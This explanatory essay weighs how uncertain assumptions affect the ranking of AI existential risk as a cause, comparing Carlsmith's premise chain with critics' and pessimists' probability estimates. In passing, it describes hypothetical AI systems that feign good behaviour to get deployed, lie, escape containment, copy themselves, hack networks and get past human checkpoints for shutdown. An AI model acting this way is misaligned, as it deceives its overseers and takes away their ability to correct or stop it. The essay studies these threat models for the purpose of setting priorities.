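# How far the priority given to AI existential risk depends on uncertain assumptions

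## The chain of assumptions and the ranking that rests on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some philanthropists and researchers rank reducing this risk at or near the top of the world's priorities, above older causes such as global health and animal welfare. Their case rests on several assumptions: people will build very capable AI, it may be misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend, in ways that harm people), it could overpower humanity, the result would be permanent, and work done now can change the outcome. Does AI risk still deserve this priority if several of these assumptions are doubtful?

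In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith set out most of the steps as six premises and assigned a probability to each. At the time he worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety, on a team that examined the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. When he left in 2025, he recalled the team's shorthand for the hypotheses it studied, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Sceptics also work from his report. Thorstad, for example, treats it as a leading formulation of the argument he disputes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

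### Six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to predict what the system would gain from holding power over people. The deadline for all six premises is 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims turn out to be true.

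Each premise has a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. From the second premise on, each credence is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that the premise is true if the earlier ones are. In a later essay, Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace. If a person in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead, and 10% sure that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill, the chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%. The credences for the six premises are multiplied in the same way.

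| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
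| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith hardly argues for the first premise. The 65% is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's studies and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work people want done. They might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. He leaves the remaining 20% for a future in which collections of narrow, specialised tools do those jobs instead.

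The third premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building unsafe ones that people would still want to release. Safe systems could be hard to build without creating much danger if the unsafe ones were so plainly unsafe that nobody wanted to release them. Carlsmith worries that developers who use machine learning search for systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that result. An unsafe system could then look good enough to release. But training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent this, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. A system that feigned good behaviour to win release would need a fairly specific set of incentives, and would have to fool people who were looking for exactly that. He puts the probability of the premise at 40%.

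The fourth premise requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expects "warning shots" before anything on that scale, incidents in which weaker systems lie, escape a contained environment or take resources without permission. Much of the 35% probability he gives to the premise being false reflects the chance that people respond well to these incidents, since companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He does not count on that response, though. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions remain an unsolved problem. AI likewise has many developers, and the reckless ones put pressure on the rest.

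A trillion dollars of damage is far short of the loss of all human control. A system that seeks power needs computing capacity, money, and either automated factories or human helpers, and it has to get them despite AI-assisted defences. A bad enough incident could also lead governments to ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith still gives the fifth premise a probability of 40%, because assuming the first four are true already means assuming that earlier safeguards failed. His premise does not require a single system to take control, since many rival systems could shut people out just as thoroughly.

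He gives the sixth premise 95% and admits he had not thought about it very much. His doubt is about what the new holders of power would do, since humanity's loss of control would harm the future less if intelligent minds tended to converge on good aims. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, and notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities.

### About 5%, and later above 10%

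Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the probabilities himself before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he was more optimistic about remedies, and that the difference was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. His near-agreement is weak support for Carlsmith's figure, since both work in the same small field. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about his own view, noting that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who came together largely because they were concerned about it. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, have since given their own probabilities for the same premises.

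Carlsmith also calls the product a lower bound, because it counts only futures in which all six premises hold. It leaves out futures in which a laboratory builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, as well as those in which someone deploys one by accident or a system that falls short of the APS definition seeks power anyway. In a made-up case from the later essay, a person is 80% confident that some future model will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%, but the full probability is 42%, because the 20% chance that the model is not scary smart, multiplied by 10%, adds 2 percentage points. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for the routes his premises miss, an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled.

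That addition covers only misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out, for instance, AI that hands too much power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates that if someone develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. On those figures, a chain that covers only loss of control leaves out about half the risk. Critics also argue that splitting a claim into many steps in itself lowers the estimate, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the case in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

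In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. The later essay explains that his earlier figures, 65% for APS systems arriving and 5% for catastrophe, implied about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine if such systems arrived. This bothered him because, when he imagined facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

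This tests consistency but adds no new evidence about AI. It also depends on how far one should trust an imagined reaction. A person with a fear of flying will feel sure on board that the plane is about to crash, but should not raise their estimate of the risk before boarding because of that. Carlsmith raises this case and calls it a judgement call. He trusts his future self more because that self will have seen more.

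In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI developer Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. His three figures measure slightly different things. The 5% covers one set of routes to catastrophe up to 2070, the 2022 revision covers power-seeking AI up to the same year, and the 2025 statement has no end date. Part of the rise may come from the claim becoming broader.

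### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the links

A person can doubt the 5% in two ways. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. For example, someone might accept the six premises but be unsure whether to give the third 20% or 60%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right steps and links, as when someone suspects that AI will transform the world without "deployment" being a distinct event. Better evidence on alignment would reduce parameter uncertainty but might not reduce structural uncertainty, because changing the six numbers cannot add a missing step.

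Carlsmith acknowledges that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. He also has a background sense that detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He says he has tried, hazily, to allow for that in his credences.

The usual tool for the first kind of doubt is sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see which of them change its answer. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into all the premises, the result ran from about 0.1% to about 40%. Halving the probability of any one of the six premises halves the total, but the premises differ in how much they could raise it. Making the sixth certain lifts the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while making the first certain lifts it to 7.9%, and making either the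 third or the fifth certain, each of which stands at 40%, lifts it to 12.8%. The two disputes that could raise the estimate most are therefore whether dangerous systems will be the tempting ones to release and whether people can contain a disaster that has already begun.

Even the low end of that range, one chance in a thousand, would be alarming when humanity could lose its entire future. But the priority given to the risk may depend on more than which estimate is correct.

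### From a probability to a priority

It does not follow. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside what anyone can do to lower the risk and how such work compares with work on other problems. To rank AI safety against another cause, a donor needs something like this:

expected good per dollar = probability of catastrophe × share of that probability a dollar removes × value at stake

As an invented example, suppose an AI catastrophe has a 5% probability and would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Suppose also that $1 billion of well-chosen work would reduce that probability by a hundredth, to 4.95%. Counting nobody born later, the work would save 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each. If the best alternative saves a life for $5,000, AI work saves twenty times as many lives per dollar.

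If the same billion dollars removes only 0.01% of the risk, AI work costs $25,000 per life saved, five times as much as the best alternative, even though the probability of catastrophe is unchanged. The break-even probability, at which AI work and the best alternative do the same expected good per dollar, is 0.25% in the first case and 25% in the second. Whether the true probability is 5% or 10% therefore does not change the ranking in either case.

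Funders call the share of the risk that a dollar removes tractability. It may well be the least certain number in the formula, and it can even be negative. Carlsmith, weighing his own move to Anthropic, writes that doubt about whether an action helps or harms is a standard problem in work on AI. A safety-minded laboratory, for example, may do useful research and also speed up the race it worries about. He thinks the company is net positive in expectation, but is less sure than he would like to be.

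Tractability can also fall for the same reason that the probability of catastrophe rises. Carlsmith reports that spending a year writing up the most promising plan he could find for safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) made him more pessimistic. In brief, the plan is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem under severe time pressure. Someone who learns that alignment is harder than expected should raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but should often lower their estimate of what the next research grant will achieve. A rise in the probability from 5% to 10% therefore need not double the priority. The same discovery could strengthen the case for a different kind of spending, such as work towards international limits on AI development.

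The last term in the formula is the value at stake. The example counted only people alive today, but many who put AI first also count the generations that would otherwise have lived, and multiply by whatever they think that future is worth. Carlsmith wrote a shorter version of his argument for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. On that view, the value at stake can be so large that even a very small probability outweighs everything else. But this value is the difference between the future without the catastrophe and the future with it, so it shrinks if some other disaster would end the good future anyway, or if life under AI rule would go better than expected.

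The formula also assumes risk neutrality. It scores a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people the same as saving a thousand people for certain. Many careful donors would choose to save the thousand, and a rule that gave less weight to unlikely large benefits would lower the score of AI work without changing any of the six premises.

Finally, AI safety's rank depends partly on how good the alternative grants are, and these enter the formula only through the comparison. Carlsmith remembers being stunned, as a trial employee, by the numbers in an analysis of campaigns for cage-free eggs. He also recalls a dinner where colleagues in global health weighed a grant that would decide which children lived, which reminded him of "where every dollar that went to my work wasn't going".

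A donor does not have to give everything to the top-ranked cause. Hedging means dividing resources so that some do good whichever assumptions turn out to be true, as a foundation does when it funds both malaria nets and AI safety research. The drawback is that some of the money goes to work the foundation thinks second best. This leaves three questions. How confident should anyone be in each assumption, and in the chain as a whole? Which assumptions would change the ranking of causes if they were wrong, and how wrong would they have to be? And should donors and institutions that cannot resolve those doubts hedge, or fund only the cause they think is best?

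## The view that catastrophe is unlikely because every step must hold

A person who is 90% sure of each of Carlsmith's six premises, taking the earlier ones as given, should be only 53% sure of his conclusion. At 80% for each premise, the figure is 26%. Some people who have studied the case for AI catastrophe doubt it for this reason. They need not find any premise absurd, but they think that several are open questions and that catastrophe requires all of them to be true. They also think that people who find the whole argument convincing tend to overlook how quickly the probability falls as premises are added.

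### Why detailed stories feel likely

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. It is always a mistake because every case of A and B is also a case of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In a version that offered just those two options, 85% of respondents chose the second, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010). People seem to have judged probability by how well each option matched the description, which sounds like a feminist and nothing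 like a bank teller.

Perhaps the participants took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, among others to be ranked by probability. People still judged the feminist bank teller more probable, giving it an average rank of 3.3, against 4.4 for the bank teller.

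Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasting are closer to the case of AI. In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge how likely both are, and that the higher number then raises their estimate.

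A story of AI takeover can lead people into the same error. In such a story, a company trains a system, the system hides its aims and copies itself to other computers, and people lose control. Each event makes the next one easier to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, warned against this error in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. He invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

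However, the experiments show that people make mistakes when they judge a story as a whole, not that any step in the story is improbable. Carlsmith guards against such mistakes by estimating the probability of each premise and multiplying. The experiments count most against someone whose confidence comes from the story's coherence. Tversky and Kahneman add that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Sceptics can argue that this bias makes people overestimate the chance of an AI takeover, because a takeover would depend on a careful plan succeeding, but their opponents can argue the same about human survival.

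Carlsmith shares some of this doubt about his own argument. The scenario he describes strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He thinks people can make some specific predictions, such as that the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter. But those predictions extend a trend, whereas his depends on a series of events that have never happened. He also says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false, so in practice he treats the steps as if they must all hold.

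Carlsmith's doubt about colleagues who share his concern also applies to himself, since he chose to write the report and to work on existential risk. This self-selection is a reason to give less weight to agreement within the group, but a real danger would also draw people to work on it. Neither doubt establishes how far to lower his 5% estimate, and a reader who lowers it because of them risks counting them twice, since Carlsmith has already tried to allow for them.

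### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A philosopher who blogs under the name Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave a probability for each of five things that could prevent this. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, restated the five in a critical reply, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the restatement was accurate.

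| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing above has | Chance of catastrophe still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Advanced AI proves unable to disempower people | 20% | 2.6% |

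Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that his 10% chance of never building such AI covers all the time until the very distant future. He thinks AI might stall at something like a chatbot, the product might not be profitable at larger scales, or governments might ban it worldwide.

Bentham's Bulldog bases his confidence in ordinary training mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers push it towards behaviour they like. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced a species that uses birth control. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the comparison fails because evolution never selected for creatures that cared about spreading their genes, whereas developers are deliberately trying to produce friendly aims.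 Developers can also train a system in many different settings and penalise harmful behaviour heavily. Some bad habits might survive this, but he would expect training to penalise a drive to kill or disempower people more than any other.

Bentham's Bulldog also cited the friendliness of existing models, which is weaker evidence. Harms replied that several had behaved antisocially and that the rest mostly looked friendly because they were too weak to do real harm. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the models had lacked agency more than they had been "nice". If so, their good behaviour is little evidence of how systems that pursue their own plans would behave.

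If ordinary training fails, researchers can still put copies of a model in the same situation repeatedly, study its internal workings, set traps in which it wrongly believes it could get away with something, and use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods developed on weak systems may stop working on much stronger ones. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates their worry with a dog that learns to behave in return for treats and then takes a pill that makes it 10,000 times smarter than any human. He agrees that the treats might not be enough, but he would be more hopeful if the dog's owners could read and edit its mind, raise its intelligence in steps, and have it help with the next step each time. Much of the difference between his 2.6% and near-certainty depends on whether alignment methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones.

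The 60% estimate for a near miss depends on a weaker system attempting something dreadful before any system could succeed. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to react as they did to Chernobyl, a single disaster that turned governments against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an incident would probably come from a much less capable AI, so people might not respond by restricting superintelligence. They add that Covid-19 did not lead to stricter laboratory safety. Bentham's Bulldog replies that tightening the rules on an established technology is quite different from banning a new one that has just killed millions of people.

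His last doubt is whether superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. There may be no cheap technology that can do it, or developing one may take experiments too large to hide. He originally put the chance that superintelligence would not be enough at 30%, and lowered it to 20% after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer.

### What makes the answer so low

The estimate is low mainly because Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about alignment, and less because the argument has many stages. The chance that both alignment stages fail is put at 9% (0.3 × 0.3), while the other three stages multiply to 29%. Someone who gave each alignment stage a 50% chance of success, and accepted everything else, would put the risk at 7.2%. The other three stages therefore offer little reassurance to a reader who is less optimistic about alignment.

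The list is a much stronger argument against near-certainty. As he points out, even a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages gives only 59% overall. To reach 90% overall, a person would need to be about 98% sure, on average, that each safeguard will fail. That is a strong claim to make about alignment research, politics and military technology all at once. The argument is weaker against someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20%, since modest changes to his numbers also produce those figures.

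Harms objects that the five stages are an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog replies to this charge that each of his probabilities already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Carlsmith notes in favour of splitting arguments up that putting a case into very few premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog sees about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. For a donor who cares about every kind of AI catastrophe, the relevant figure from his estimates is therefore closer to 10%.

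More generally, he is cautious because many people have predicted human extinction and all of them have been wrong. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, so these failures are weaker evidence than the failures of other kinds of forecast. But they do show how easily people produce extinction stories that sound plausible and are hard to refute.

### Chances to stop

Other sceptics focus less on probabilities and more on the decisions people could still make. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from the popular press and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Its main premises are that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints, and that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one. The conclusion is that people can prevent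 the catastrophe.

They list five checkpoints:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to develop a fully automated economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and so would want to preserve humanity, much as people need plants for oxygen. They added that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before creating one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening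 and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though from malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument weak at every checkpoint after superintelligence is built. By definition, such a system greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, including persuasion and planning. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

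They think the decision whether to build it is more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from doing so. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. On cooperation, they cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. No leading laboratory joined it.

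This assessment seems right about a full superintelligence, but dividing the future into before and after superintelligence leaves out the period that matters most to Bentham's Bulldog. In that period, a system might be able to kill many people and still be far too weak to defeat a determined response. Objections that follow from the definition of superintelligence don't apply to such a system, but the problems of recognition and cooperation remain, because people would have to interpret the incident correctly and agree on what to do.

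People may also have an opportunity to stop a dangerous system and not take it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five checkpoints and people have an even chance of stopping the system at each. If the chances are independent, it gets past all five about 3% of the time. But if there is a 50% chance of a commercial or military race so intense that nobody stops at any checkpoint, the chance of the system getting past all of them is at least 50%, however many there are. Adding checkpoints is reassuring only to the extent that people would fail to stop at them for different reasons.

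### A forecast of 0.4%

The same method has produced much lower probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for the Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human tasks at or below the cost of human labor. It lists ten steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

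| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
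| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3% unlikely, and wrote that getting above 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities.

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made some of these steps look more likely than *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* estimated. Its 60% for the algorithms now looks low, with more than sixteen years left, although no system yet does nearly all human work. The requirement that AI learn faster than humans looked doubtful from the start. A commenter on the paper objected that AI developers already get round slow learning by training on a great deal of experience in parallel, and that AI would probably transform the world well before it learned as quickly as a person. If the commenter is right, the step was never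 necessary, and including it cut the final estimate by more than half. The $25 step is harder to judge because it puts a price on a system that does not exist yet.

Treating the first two steps as certain raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.7%, and treating the third as certain too raises it to about 10%. A reader could therefore accept all three steps and still think transformative AGI by 2043 unlikely, because of robots, factories, power supplies and the chance of war. Events have not refuted the forecast, but they have shown how much it depended on a few early judgements about software and cost.

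Some readers also objected that the steps were correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that they had already allowed for this in their numbers. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, assumed that the software had succeeded, and they would have put it much lower otherwise. This is a fair answer if the adjustment is large enough, and it would need to be large, because there would be an enormous incentive to build chips once cheap AGI software existed.

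The risk of catastrophe could be higher than 0.4%, because the systems in Carlsmith's argument need not do every job, be cheap or have good robots to control. The forecast also stops at 2043. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right, most of the danger comes after that, which gives researchers more time to work on the problem.

### What a 2.6% risk calls for

Bentham's Bulldog says that a risk as large as his estimate is insane, and he thinks a person is much more likely to die because a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone than in a car accident. He compares the world's situation to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. He wants far more effort to go into preventing an AI catastrophe and encourages readers to look for jobs in alignment.

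He distinguishes this from making AI the top priority. He sorts opinions about misaligned AI into four groups. If the risk is between roughly 10% and 75%, he writes, it should be by far the world's leading priority. He places himself in the group below, from about 0.2% to 10%, where the world should be doing much more but will probably be fine. He also thinks most of the value at stake lies in futures that people survive but that turn out much worse than they could have. A donor who agreed with him might give generously to alignment research and still put more money into something else.

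His estimate also affects which AI work looks best. He worries that near-certainty of doom leads people to think only a worldwide ban is worth pursuing. If the risk is 2.6%, he thinks, alignment research is hugely important and many other measures can help. Harms rejects this account of the other side, noting that he does alignment research at MIRI himself. He says they disagree about whether that research can succeed without a halt to give it time.

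Lowering the estimated risk of catastrophe from Carlsmith's original 5% to 2.6% need not halve the expected good of a dollar spent on AI safety, because greater optimism about alignment can also mean that the dollar achieves more. Suppose extra research raised the chance that better alignment methods succeed from 70% to 73%. With Bentham's Bulldog's other numbers unchanged, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 2.6% to 2.3%. That would save about 20 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation.

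## The view that catastrophe can come by many routes

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best an even chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, so on Silver's reasoning his chance should have been 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at about 75%, and he won the nomination.

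In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate a mistake he thinks is common, which is to split an event into stages, give each stage a modest probability, and multiply these to get a tiny number. This method makes almost any event look unlikely, including events that then happen. Nate Soares and Max Harms think the low estimates of AI risk from Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog contain the same mistake. Soares also thinks the sceptics have the problem backwards, because many different failures could end in catastrophe, while survival needs a long list of things to go right.

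### Three mistakes in one

The fallacy Yudkowsky describes has three parts, one of which is failing to update enough on the earlier steps. To estimate the probability of a later stage, people have to suppose that the earlier stages have already happened, and they rarely change their minds enough when they are only supposing. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but to judge Trump's chances at the fifth stage he had to imagine what he would think of Trump after watching him win for months. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead used the opinion he already held in August.

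Another part is ignoring other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as happened in the same election. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

The last is giving middling probabilities to every stage. The markets' 75% estimate in March required something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. A pundit who gave either figure would have sounded rash, especially to readers who had learned that people are usually overconfident. But if nobody will go above 60% or 70% for any stage, a person can make the overall probability as low as they like by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

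If Silver's even odds for each of the first four stages were fair, and 75% was right for the last two together, he should have given Trump a 4.7% chance at the start. That is three times the figure he got by multiplying his estimates, but it is still a forecast that Trump would lose. Arbital acknowledges that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. One surprising election can't show how often the method misleads people.

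### Steps that share a cause

Failing to update matters most when the steps share a cause. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires that training fails to give a system safe aims, that its developers release it anyway, and that people then fail to contain it. Each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the probabilities gives 12.5%.

Suppose the world is one of two kinds, and nobody knows which. In a "hard" world, AI is difficult to control and institutions are careless, so each of the three steps has a 90% chance of happening. In an "easy" world, each has a 10% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step taken alone is 50% likely. But all three happen 72.9% of the time in the hard world and 0.1% of the time in the easy one, for an average of 36.5%. This is nearly three times the 12.5% chance if the steps were independent and each 50% likely.

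Multiplying the right conditional probabilities also gives 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, the chance of being in the hard world rises from 50% to 90%, so the second step is 82% likely. After the second step, the hard world is almost certain and the third step is 89% likely. Someone who updates too little, using 50%, 65% and 70%, gets only 23%.

This correction can't raise the answer above 50% here, because all three steps together can't be more likely than the least likely of them. The example also assumes that its steps are linked, and the steps towards AI catastrophe may not be. Carlsmith, replying to Soares, doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds to the danger. The best link he could find comes from the evidence. If the first few predictions in a pessimist's chain came true, the pessimist would probably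 be right about AI more generally, and the later predictions would deserve more trust.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) centres its case on this. It compares the forecaster to a trader who has lost money on three different shares in three days. Even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated, the trader should hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth. The post also examines the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his six premises. In 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. The post warns that this result deserves almost no trust. Even if it held up, it would show only that opinions about the premises are correlated, which could come from temperament as easily as from a real connection between the events.

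Two of Carlsmith's premises do seem to be linked in reality. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so if Carlsmith's fourth premise is true, his fifth is very likely. Carlsmith replied sympathetically and was considering changing the fifth premise for that reason. Raising its probability from 40% to 70% would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to 9.0%.

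### The same six premises at 5%, 30% and 69%

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares estimated probabilities for the three-premise version of the argument: 85% that powerful AI becomes feasible by 2070, 95% that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and 95% that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%. He then gave off-the-cuff estimates for the six-premise version. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also gave estimates for all six premises.

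| Premise (by 2070, given those above) | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
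| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Soares's own answer fell by eight percentage points when the number of premises doubled. He took this as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy, and his actual estimate is higher than either answer.

He suspects that the format produced Carlsmith's 5%. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which comes to 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's figure is between the two. Carlsmith also got about 5% from three premises, but this is only slight evidence against the suspicion, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

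The table is better evidence. People who thought the answers were mostly yes reached estimates of 30% and 69% using the same six questions, so the format does not force a low estimate. Much of the difference between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from the third and fifth premises. Changing only those two to Soares's figures would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 27%.

Their disagreement there is mostly about how AI companies will behave and what researchers will learn, rather than about probability theory. Soares expects AI companies to be under so much pressure that they will release systems that don't look very safe. He imagines developers finding a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retraining it until the plans stop appearing, and carrying on. Carlsmith thinks company leaders who saw such plans would react much more strongly. He also expects researchers to spend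 years working with weaker systems and to learn about the real problem from them. He thinks his estimate differs from Soares's because he gives some weight to the hopeful answer on many questions where Soares is more than 90% sure of the bad one, and these differences add up. Anyone deciding between 5% and 69% has to take a view on those questions rather than accuse either man of a fallacy.

### What survival would need

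Soares also objects that sceptics always treat catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. In his reversed example, humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they show that the same cautious way of assigning probabilities can make catastrophe look likely when survival is the outcome that requires several conditions.

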